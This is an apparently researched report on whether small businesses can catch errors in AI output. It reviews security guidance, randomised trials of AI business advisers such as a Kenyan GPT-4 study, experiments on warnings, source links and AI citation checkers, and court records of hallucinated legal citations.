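| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, for government and industry | No broad access for agents | Agents may use only approved tools | Filter and validate inputs | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |

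The agencies' agreement on confidential data is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, because they work together and draw on each other's documents. The British and Canadian agencies both helped write the joint guidance, and Singapore's standard lists British, Canadian and Australian security schemes among its references.

Small firms often have to adapt advice written for others. Singapore's June 2026 addendum on AI agents is for "system owners", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026). Ireland's cyber agency wrote the *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) for public bodies. A sole trader may get more from advice for the general public, such as the Singaporean advisory described in Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA and IMDA issue generative AI advisory* (2026). The advisory tells individuals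 to protect personal information and verify AI content before relying on or sharing it.

### Whether small firms can carry it out

Gaurav Keerthi, a former deputy chief executive of Singapore's cyber agency, argues in *Why Singapore's AI Push Needs a Cyber Layer* (2026) that more awareness won't solve the problem. Small firms, he says, lack the people to do continuous security work and can't afford to buy it at the prices large companies pay. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he now runs a company that sells managed security to small firms.

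Keerthi's main evidence is that by early 2026 fewer than one in 400 of Singapore's roughly 357,000 small and medium-sized businesses, or under 900 firms, had earned the Cyber Essentials mark. This shows that few wanted or could get a certificate, but a firm can follow the same advice without paying an assessor to confirm it. Keerthi also writes that certification works for medium-sized firms with a compliance officer and that the smallest firms ignore it. This is plausible, although he gives no breakdown by size.

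Keerthi also points to a risk that the Australian and New Zealand guide, which covers ready-made services, leaves out. Owners with no technical training now build their own software by describing it to an AI, and they can't read the code to judge whether it is safe. He cites a 2025 test by the security company Veracode in which 45% of AI-generated code introduced known weaknesses. Today's models may do better, but these owners are still unlikely to notice the weaknesses that remain.

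Keerthi wants the government to reserve at least 10% of its digital and AI grants for security. Singapore already subsidises up to 70% of the cost of a security consultant for eligible firms, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA's Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust Marks expanded to Include Cloud Security* (2025). On a bill of S$5,000, a firm would pay as little as S$1,500. This could make several measures feasible, including restricting access and assessing suppliers.

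A certificate may also cover less than a customer assumes. Singapore's standard lets a firm certify a single business unit or location, and AI security is an optional part of the scope. An owner who sees the mark on a chatbot supplier's website should ask whether the certificate covers AI security and the chatbot.

To include AI in its assessment, a firm must check its AI tools' output for manipulation or hallucinations. Assessors may inspect documents to evaluate how the firm has designed its measures, so they can confirm that the lettings agency has a review procedure. Whether that procedure catches a wrong VAT answer depends on the reviewer.

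## Trials that gave business owners an AI adviser

Randomised trials, unlike surveys and official guidance, can show whether business owners who take advice from AI end up better or worse off. Chance decides who gets the AI, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the AI. The most relevant trial with small firms took place in Kenya between May and November 2023.

### The Kenyan trial

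Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, followed 640 business owners who sold food or clothes, farmed, ran cybercafes or worked in other trades. They recruited the owners through a Facebook advert that didn't mention AI. The typical owner was about 26, and the businesses made an average monthly profit of 19,550 Kenyan shillings, roughly $120.

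The researchers gave 322 owners access to an adviser on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. The guides served as a placebo, and the researchers found no sign that owners used them.

The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions, and an owner could type a number to hear more about one of them. The researchers spent months adapting it to Kenyan businesses with little money. They warned owners that its advice might be wrong or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow.

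Owners reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profit in three surveys before the adviser was introduced and four afterwards, and 97% completed all seven. The researchers combined the four revenue and profit measures into one index of performance.

The version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* published in *Management Science* reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But the researchers had planned in advance to split the owners at the median of their performance before the trial. Low performers with the AI did nearly 10% worse than low performers without it, while high performers may have done over 15% better with it. The two effects differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the businesses' results vary.

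The evidence for the low performers' loss is stronger than the evidence for the high performers' gain. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this large if the AI made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-value for the gain was 0.07, or 0.09 after a correction for testing several results at once. The corrected p-value for the loss was 0.02. The title of the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, therefore makes the gain sound more certain than it is.

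### How the researchers traced the gap

The researchers had all 4,810 messages that owners sent to the adviser, along with its replies, so they could look for where low and high performers diverged. Nearly nine in ten owners with access asked it something. Low performers sent a median of nine messages and high performers sent eight, and both groups received a median of 15 suggestions. They asked about similar topics, such as finding customers, managing money and raising livestock.

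In a 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues looked for subtler differences by converting each owner's questions into a list of numbers that represents the questions' meaning. They then trained a program to predict from these lists whether an owner was a low or high performer. It did no better than always picking the larger group, and it also failed when trained on the AI's replies.

Both groups also acted on what they read. If the adviser had used a word with an owner, that word was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in the owner's later description of changes to the business, after controlling for the words in the owner's own questions.

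The groups made different changes. One low performer with the AI reported discounting some products and painting the shop as advertising. A high performer who ran a cybercafe started renting out gaming accessories and credited the AI with the idea. Another found other sources of power for blackouts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also describes a car-wash owner who brought in a popular detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

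According to the researchers, low performers picked generic suggestions from a mixed list, while high performers picked ones that fitted their business. Price cuts and advertising lose money unless they bring in enough extra customers.

The appendix to the published paper lets a reader test part of this explanation. It gives the share of owners who mentioned discounts or advertising among their changes, here combined with the estimated effect of the AI:

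| Owners | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 41% | 53% |
| High performers | 55% | 50% |

The AI raised the share of low performers who mentioned discounts or advertising by 12 percentage points. The share fell among high performers, but by little enough that it could be chance. High performers without the AI still mentioned discounts or advertising slightly more often than low performers with it, so discounts and advertising can't be bad for business in general. They may pay off only for a shop with healthy margins or plenty of passing trade, which would fit the researchers' account. Something else may instead have caused the losses, since the owners rarely said how large a discount was or what it did to profit.

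This explanation is less certain than the loss itself. The researchers settled on it after seeing the data. They had planned seven sets of survey questions about possible causes, including management practices and time management, but the answers showed no consistent pattern. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues instead attributed the losses to low performers asking for help with harder tasks. Later versions drop this claim and report that low and high performers asked similar questions.

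### Checking a fact and judging advice

The VAT question about the plumber's bill has a right answer, available from the official guidance or an accountant. Official guidance doesn't cover whether the lettings agency should cut its fees. Cutting fees could help one agency and hurt another, and an owner who tries it may still not know whether it helped, because business also rises and falls for other reasons.

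Suppose the agency charges £144 a month to manage a flat, and an AI tool suggests cutting the fee to £120 to attract landlords. If each flat costs the agency £96 a month to look after, profit per flat falls from £48 to £24, and the agency needs twice as many flats to earn the same total. If each flat costs only £60, profit per flat falls from £84 to £60, and the agency needs 40% more flats.

An owner who knows the cost per flat can do this sum in a minute, but without that figure, reading more about pricing won't help them judge the suggestion. Facts can mostly be checked against sources outside the firm, while advice often has to be checked against the firm's own records. This also complicates the exposure formula. The same suggestion can be sound at one firm and an error at another, so no test of the AI alone could give its error rate for advice.

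Otis and colleagues print two conversations in full that show what judging advice can involve. In one, a high performer ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus. When the adviser suggested more distinctive dishes, the owner objected that they would cost more to make and that low-income customers might not pay for them. When it suggested collecting feedback, the owner said many customers were travellers, whose opinions might not apply to everyday trade. The adviser could not have had this information unless the owner supplied it, and it changed its suggestions in response.

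A low-performing owner who sold milk asked what else to stock. The adviser listed five kinds of product and recommended asking customers first and starting with a small quantity. The owner chose the fifth, other dairy products, but later wrote that reliable suppliers were hard to find and customers disliked the new products. After the owner reported that yoghurt hadn't worked, the adviser suggested making cheese, among other things. The milk seller had followed a reasonable suggestion and may have been unlucky. The researchers chose these conversations as examples, so it's unclear how typical either owner was.

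In *Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026) worked with entrepreneurs who had used an AI tool to write business plans. The tool linked each claim in a plan to what the entrepreneur had originally typed. At workshops in Maryland, 14 people assessed their plans alone, then in pairs, then as a group. The links can help owners spot a wrong price or an invented product, because they know their own business, but not judge whether the plan would make money, though other participants might have a view on that. The work was at an early stage and had no comparison group, so it doesn't establish that the method catches more errors.

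### What the trial shows about verification capacity

The Kenyan trial comes closest to directly testing whether owners who are worse at judging AI output are harmed more by it. Owners received similar advice but got different results, as one would expect if some were better at rejecting bad suggestions.

But the researchers randomised access to the AI, not how well each business was doing beforehand. High performers may have had better judgment, or they may have had more savings, more customers and a better location. An owner without savings might recognise that renting out gaming accessories is a better idea than offering a discount, but still offer the discount because they can't afford to buy the accessories. Researchers could separate the effects of judgment and money by measuring how well owners rate suggestions before the trial starts, or by giving some owners help with choosing.

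In an article from Columbia Business School, David Holtz, one of the researchers, says there is some evidence that human coaches who supplement AI advice can provide what it lacks. He estimates that the AI adviser cost only a few dollars per participant, so the coaches' time would probably account for most of the cost of combining the two.

Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to make up for not knowing the business. About 36% of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and the AI's effect on them didn't differ significantly from its effect on the other owners. The warning about bad advice didn't prevent the low performers' losses, but everyone with the adviser got that warning, so the trial can't show whether the losses would have been larger without it.

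One weakness of the trial is that owners reported their own revenue and profit. Still, people who want to please researchers would tend to exaggerate the benefits of a free tool, and the low performers reported the opposite. A bigger problem is that the trial followed owners for less than three months after they got the adviser, and advertising might take longer than that to pay for itself.

The trial also used GPT-4, which was among the best models available in 2023 but is far behind current ones. The only information it had about each business was what the owner typed, and owners' questions averaged about 14 words. A current tool connected to a firm's accounts could work out how many extra sales would make up for a discount before suggesting it. That might help low performers most, provided their records are accurate, but the Kenyan result can't show whether it would.

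All 640 businesses were small, so the trial compares stronger small firms with weaker ones and can't show whether small firms lose more from AI errors than large ones. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, the researchers note that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes. A bad discount could therefore hurt a Kenyan kiosk more than a supermarket, even if the kiosk's owner and the supermarket's manager judged it equally well.

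### Skilled consultants also followed wrong answers

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports another 2023 experiment with GPT-4, this time on people with plenty of training, 758 staff at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. About half of them had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed the task so that the spreadsheet seemed complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss those details.

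Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% got the answer right, compared with 70.6% of those who used it. A third group used AI after an introduction to writing good prompts, and only 60% of them were right, although the difference between the two AI groups could be chance. Both AI groups finished faster. Graders who didn't know the correct answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when those recommendations were wrong.

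Unlike the Kenyan owners, these consultants had a task with a correct answer and the documents that contained it. Many still missed the AI's mistake, as the clinician reading X-rays did. The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the figures don't show how often consultants make mistakes in ordinary work. A current model might well solve it.

The other half of the consultants worked on 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing shoe ideas and drafting a press release. The AI improved everyone's work on these tasks, and those who had scored lower beforehand gained the most, the reverse of the Kenyan pattern. A struggling shopkeeper given five suggestions still has to choose one and carry it out, whereas a weak writer can use a good press release as it stands.

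### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Small sellers can also benefit from AI without judging its advice. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports several large randomised experiments at an online retail platform whose sellers are mostly small businesses. The platform added AI to particular workflows and compared each with the existing version. The AI raised sales overall, by amounts that varied with the workflow. One technical team built all the tools, and the platform tested them on its sellers' behalf, on a scale that no single shop could match. This is a reason for small firms to prefer AI features that somebody has tested on a specific job, though a platform will test whether a feature raises its own sales, which may not raise a seller's profit.

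Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran a trial with 515 high-growth start-ups (*Mapping AI into Production*). Koning also worked on the Kenyan trial. This time, firms in both groups received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). One group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the other attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

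The start-ups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour didn't change. Without hiring technical staff, one firm built an AI system to classify work, check compliance and price bids. The firm's revenue went from zero to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

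The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, meaning that the most successful start-ups with the case studies earned much more than the most successful ones without them. This doesn't show that those firms were ahead before the trial, so it doesn't replicate the result from Kenya, where researchers sorted owners by their earlier performance and found that the weaker half lost money. The start-up results do suggest that learning where to use AI can matter a great deal even when everyone has the same tools. However, founders of high-growth start-ups are an unusual group, and the trial didn't measure how many AI errors they caught.

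A smaller experiment suggests that more structure helps beginners. *Business Model Design Support System Using Generative AI* (Watanabe and Uchihira, 2025) describes a tool for small and medium-sized firms that guides users through set prompts and draws on a database of real business models. Beginners benefited most, while experts could manage with an ordinary chatbot. If that held for real decisions, a guided tool might protect owners like those who lost money in Kenya. But participants only designed business models, so the study didn't test whether the beginners' ideas would make money.

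*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of existing research, also lists owners' expertise, their personal traits and how they use AI among the conditions that influence whether it helps them. This supports the idea that judgment matters, but the review does not include a new trial.

*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026), registered in June 2026, is a randomised trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala that may provide the next close comparison. Half of the entrepreneurs get a customised AI mentor meant to help them understand their customers and increase demand. The researchers will track business practices and performance over several surveys. The registration does not include results yet.

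## Experiments on helping people catch AI mistakes

The Kenyan trial couldn't show whether warnings help, but smaller experiments can. In most, researchers put errors into AI answers, give some participants a warning, a link or another kind of help, and count how many errors each group accepts.

### Doubting, checking and acting

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people use AI answers and distinguishes three steps. Skepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means comparing it with another source, which a person can do without finding the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision.

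A wrong rent increase letter can get past the lettings agency's property manager at any of these steps. She may never wonder whether the law has changed. She may wonder, but rely on an out-of-date article from 2024. Or she may find the new rule but send the letter anyway because the landlord is waiting.

All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification, two examined skepticism, and none examined all three. Reliance is the easiest to record, because a researcher only has to compare a participant's final answer with the AI's. Researchers can't observe skepticism directly, and asking about it during the task could cause it. Participants may verify an answer in another browser tab, where the researcher can't see them do it.

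A person's final answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. In a medical trial by Bean and colleagues, described by Blanchard and colleagues, AI models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their ordinary resources. The people using the models may have left out symptoms, misread the models' answers or not believed them, and each problem needs a different remedy.

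### General warnings

A general warning is easy to give, but it can only raise doubt and doesn't help anyone check. Blanchard and colleagues describe two discouraging results. Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the notice made no detectable difference to how much they followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false claims it had written. People trusted AI less in general, but the claims influenced them about as much as before.

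Bo, Wan and Anderson got a better result on one task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They asked 400 American online workers to answer two hard reasoning questions from the law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem.

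On the reasoning questions, participants without the reminder switched to the AI's answer in 66% of cases where switching would have helped and 56% of cases where it wouldn't. With the reminder, the figures were 71% and 44%. The reminder made participants better at telling good advice from bad, rather than more suspicious of all of it.

The reminder brought no clear improvement on the jars. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this kind, covering three sorts of help. Only one passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.04, and it could easily be due to chance. They also expect people to start ignoring a reminder that never changes.

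The other two kinds of help were highlighting the words the model was least sure of and giving an argument without stating the answer. Both made people reject more bad advice on the reasoning questions, but people seem to have rejected more good advice too.

The lettings agency shouldn't count the small print under the chat window as a control. A reminder about a specific risk is probably better. For example, the owner could put two questions at the top of the rent increase template, asking whether the letter goes with a section 13 notice and when the rent last went up. Nobody has tested these questions, but the property manager can't answer them without looking something up.

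### Links and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested two features that chatbots already provide, explanations and links to sources. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

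| What Theta gave | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit when it was wrong.

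The best format for a firm depends on how often its tool is wrong and how much harm comes from accepting a wrong answer or doubting a right one. If the tool is right 90% of the time and staff behave as the participants did in the experiment, they would be right 74% of the time with links and an explanation, compared with 69% with links alone. But accepting a wrong answer may cost the lettings agency £400, while doubting a right one may take only the time to look again. On these figures, links alone are better once accepting a wrong answer does about seven times as much harm as doubting a right one.

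Kim and colleagues tracked clicks and found that 189 of the 308 participants opened none of the links. This fits the public survey, in which only a quarter of people described comparing AI output with other sources. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Most of those who clicked still got the answer wrong, although the links were real and generally accurate.

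Three of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. When asked about Brazil, Theta answered "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Contradictions like this made participants less likely to agree with the wrong answer, but 70% of those who saw one still agreed, compared with 83% of those who saw a consistent explanation.

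At the agency, "check the source" should therefore mean finding the sentence that settles the point, not just opening the page. The property manager could ask the chatbot for a short answer and a link to the official page, then copy that sentence into the file next to the letter. Copying it ensures that she has found it, and if she can't find it, she holds the letter. The rule will fail if the linked page is wrong, so the agency needs a list of acceptable sites, such as the government's.

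### The document, a few passages or an explanation

Checking an AI answer can mean searching a long document. In March, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, published an experiment that compared three ways of doing this. They gave 162 American online workers 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, a wrong answer about an article on a Scottish bird gave the location as Alberta instead of Scotland.

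One group got the whole article. Another got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in an ordinary keyword search. The last group got an explanation written by an AI model.

| What participants had | Seconds per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% |
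| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% | About 2% |

The last two columns follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates. Let a be the share of right answers that people accept and d the share of wrong answers they catch. With 30% of answers wrong, accuracy is 0.7a + 0.3d, and the acceptance rate is 0.7a + 0.3(1 − d). Accuracy minus the acceptance rate is therefore 0.3(2d − 1). For the explanation group, that difference is 80.8% minus 86.5%, or −5.7 percentage points, so the group caught about 40% of wrong answers.

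This is the same d as in the simple model of error exposure. The explanation group caught only about half as many errors as the other two groups, but it accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for most of the lost accuracy. The differences in overall accuracy among the three groups are small enough to be due to chance. A firm that judged its checkers by overall accuracy would miss the difference in how many errors they caught.

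Reading the article took about 20 seconds longer per answer than reading the explanation, which costs roughly 9p at £15 an hour. If 3% of outputs are wrong and each uncaught error costs £400, raising the share of errors caught (d) from 40% to 74% saves about £4 per output. A lease is much longer than a news article, though, so the extra reading time would be greater, and reading retrieved passages instead of the whole document would save more of it.

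Passages worked about as well as the whole article for simple facts such as a location. The whole article gave the highest accuracy for answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats to an animal, although its lead over passages could be due to chance. Similarly, the agency's negotiator could check one date in a lease by searching for a keyword and reading the paragraph around it. To check an AI summary of the tenant's repair duties, she needs to read the relevant part of the lease, because a search for "repair" won't find a duty that the lease calls "making good".

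The experiment tested AI explanations under less favorable conditions than its headline result suggests. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received. A model with neutral instructions might have exposed more errors. Still, an owner who asks a chatbot to explain its VAT answer is also asking it to justify that answer.

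Rewording the explanation doesn't seem to solve this. Zhu and colleagues also tried making explanations more structured, more formal or simpler, and making the least certain ones sound less confident, but none of these changes reliably helped the AI models that acted as readers to spot errors. Two methods that brought in other information did help. For maths, a model compared the explanation with several alternative answers and pointed out disagreements. That method failed for factual questions, but having a stronger model check each claim and mark the false ones helped.

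If the agency uses a chatbot to split a month's rent between two tenants, it can reasonably check the result by asking in three new chats and comparing the totals. This check is much weaker for the VAT question, because the chatbot may repeat the same wrong rule each time.

### Descriptions of where the tool fails

A person can doubt an AI's answer because it looks odd or because they know that AI often gets that kind of question wrong. A wrong VAT answer usually doesn't look odd, so the owner needs to know that AI is unreliable on such questions. Blanchard and colleagues consider specific information about an AI's weaknesses more promising than general warnings. As evidence, they cite an experiment that, by their account, improved error checking and appropriate reliance across three kinds of task.

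*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) had 225 people spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite photographs or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw suggestions from a simulated AI, and some saw both the suggestions and notes about the AI's weak spots. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but on only three of the ten in its weak spots, such as very short reviews or two similar woodpeckers. A typical note said that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item.

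People with the notes did better than people without any AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite photographs. Compared with people who had the AI but no notes, they did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks. The woodpeckers were the only case where the notes clearly helped people correct the AI. The gain on the reviews came mostly from people trusting the AI more on ordinary items.

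Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people couldn't act on the notes about reviews. Someone who learns that the AI is bad at short reviews still doesn't know whether a particular short review is fake, whereas people given notes about woodpeckers could look at the bird again.

A useful list of the AI's weak spots would therefore give the agency's staff an action for each one, such as reading the official page before raising a rent, or finding out who hired the plumber before asking the accountant about VAT. The owner can add to the list whenever somebody catches a mistake. The list will be incomplete, and staff may trust the AI too much on anything not listed.

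### Answering before looking

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for any design that makes people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. In the first design, they chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

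When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away followed it 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, that fell to 48%, and the rate of finding the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs closed less than half of the gap.

Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), compared with 42% for those who had no AI. Forcing led people to accept fewer bad suggestions, but it seems to have made some people reject good ones too. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a short wait.

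Answering a question before seeing AI advice protects people mainly when their first answer is good. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone committed to an answer first, but the group without extra help still followed useless advice 56% of the time. That figure overstates the harm. Only 36% of first answers to the reasoning questions were right, so many people were swapping one wrong answer for another.

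For the agency, this suggests writing down a rough answer before asking the AI when the subject is familiar and the stakes are high. A negotiator who has written down £1,150 a month for a flat will notice if the AI suggests £1,500, and the note takes a few seconds. If the owner can't write down even a rough answer about VAT, nobody in the office can judge the reply, and it may be better to pay the accountant. Doing this for every email would waste time, because most AI drafts are harmless.

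### Training

Official guides recommend training staff to check AI output, but there is little experimental evidence that such training works. The only training in Blanchard and colleagues' table of studies is an introduction to prompt writing that some Boston Consulting Group staff received. It didn't help them avoid GPT-4's mistake, but it didn't teach them to find errors either, so the result is weak evidence of whether a course on checking would help.

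Practice may matter more than instruction. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, people with notes about the AI's weak spots improved as they worked through the 30 items on both tasks where the notes seemed useful. On the reviews, their accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points per item. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, so it is only weak evidence for spending half an hour on real rent letters and VAT questions rather than on a general talk about what AI is.

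### AI that checks AI

A firm without a lawyer or an accountant might hope to use one AI to check another. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested this at Princeton University on legal citations, where mistakes are fairly easy to define.

Researchers first measured how often AI invents citations. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The early models invented around 25% of their citations. A GPT-4o model from 2024 had the lowest rate, at 1.23%, but the rate was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

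The rise looks largest when GPT-5.1 is compared with the best of the earlier models, but its rate was still far below that of GPT-3.5. The newer models also made the task harder by citing more cases per document and choosing less famous ones, while GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases. Whatever the reason for the rise, somebody checking the document has more citations to look up, and each is harder to find.

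For the checking test, Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 short legal passages, most of them from real court briefs, and put errors into about half of them. The AI had to mark every error and could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions.

Three measures describe how well a checker does. Recall is the share of real errors that it marks. Precision is the share of its marks that are real errors. F1 combines them into one figure, which is low if either is low:

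F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), and 40.8% of the items it flagged were actual errors (its precision), for an F1 score of 55.0%. At those rates, if a set of documents contained 100 errors, GPT-5 would find about 84 and raise about 122 false alarms.

Search tools made a large difference. Without them, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. With them, it found every non-existent case and every wrong case name in the test. It also found 83% of the passages that misstated what a real case had decided. These errors are the most similar to the problem a lettings agency faces when a real law is cited with the wrong rule. It found only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because the free database often lacks page numbers.

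Missing records also caused false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that didn't turn up in CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly marked a quarter of them as errors, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked two thirds. But some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were real typing mistakes that lawyers had made years before, so the researchers corrected their answer key.

The paper also includes a newer system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. Its precision was much better, at 76.1%, but its recall was only 62.8%, for an F1 score of 68.8%. For every 100 errors, it would find about 63 and raise about 20 false alarms. Both companies have since released newer models, which may well do better.

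Claude Code has the higher F1 score, but GPT-5 may suit some firms better because it caught more errors in the test passages. It also raised about five more false alarms for each extra error it caught. That ratio depends on how common errors are, and roughly a quarter of the citations in the collection contained one. If only 3% did, and each system still wrongly marked the same share of correct citations as in the test, GPT-5 would raise about 50 more false alarms per extra error. About one in 16 of the citations it marked would contain an error, compared with about one in four for Claude Code.

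If resolving a false alarm costs £2, then 50 false alarms cost £100, which is worth paying to catch a £400 error. If each one requires asking the accountant at £50 a question, they cost £2,500. So a firm should prefer a checker that catches more errors if it can easily look things up, and one with fewer false alarms if it can't. A clean report doesn't prove there are no errors, since GPT-5 missed about one error in six and Claude Code missed more than one in three.

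The checker worked because it had access to the source, and the agency can copy that even though it will rarely cite American court cases. The property manager can give an AI tool the official guidance and the draft letter with the tenant's name removed. She can ask it to list each statement about the law beside the sentence in the guidance that supports it, then read the pairs herself. This leaves the searching to the AI and the decision to her, as in the passages condition that Irons and colleagues tested.

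### From paid volunteers to a busy owner

Most participants in these experiments were American online workers paid a few dollars for a short task. Bo and colleagues added bonuses for right answers, but the average bonus was seven cents. An owner with £400 at stake has a much stronger reason to check and knows the business but, unlike the participants, also has to deal with phone calls and tenants.

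How closely people are watched may matter as much as money. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Nobody is watching at the agency, so the lower figure is probably the better guide, and even that may be too high.

The simulated AIs were also wrong between a quarter and half of the time, far more often than AI tools are in ordinary office work, so participants soon had reason to be on guard. An owner whose tool is wrong 3% of the time may see thirty good answers in a row and stop checking. Several researchers also excluded inattentive participants. Irons and colleagues left out people who hadn't opened the evidence, so their catch rates apply only to those who had.

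For these reasons, the comparisons between groups are more useful to a firm than the percentages. A busy owner, too, will probably catch fewer errors after reading a fluent justification than after reading the source, but is much less likely to catch exactly 74% of them. None of these studies followed a small firm over months, so they also can't show whether any habit lasts.

The agency can roughly estimate its own catch rate by copying the researchers' method. The owner changes one fact, such as a notice period or a deposit, in each of ten old AI drafts and mixes them with unchanged ones. The property manager then checks them all as she normally would. Ten errors are enough to tell apart the two checkers in the simple model. Someone who catches 80% of errors will find at least six of the ten about 97% of the time, while someone who catches 30% will do so only about 5% of the time. The property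 manager will probably try harder because she knows it is a test, so her everyday catch rate is likely to be lower. The owner can only plant errors they know about, so the accountant still needs to handle the VAT question.

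## Court rulings and reported incidents

Court rulings are the best record of AI errors that people failed to catch. A chatbot invents a court decision, a lawyer or someone without a lawyer cites it, and a judge later describes the error in a ruling. Many of these lawyers run small businesses, alone or with a few colleagues, so the rulings provide some evidence on whether small firms are worse at checking AI output.

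### How many cases there are

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting rulings in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on material AI made up. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, also includes some rulings in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,203 cases in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

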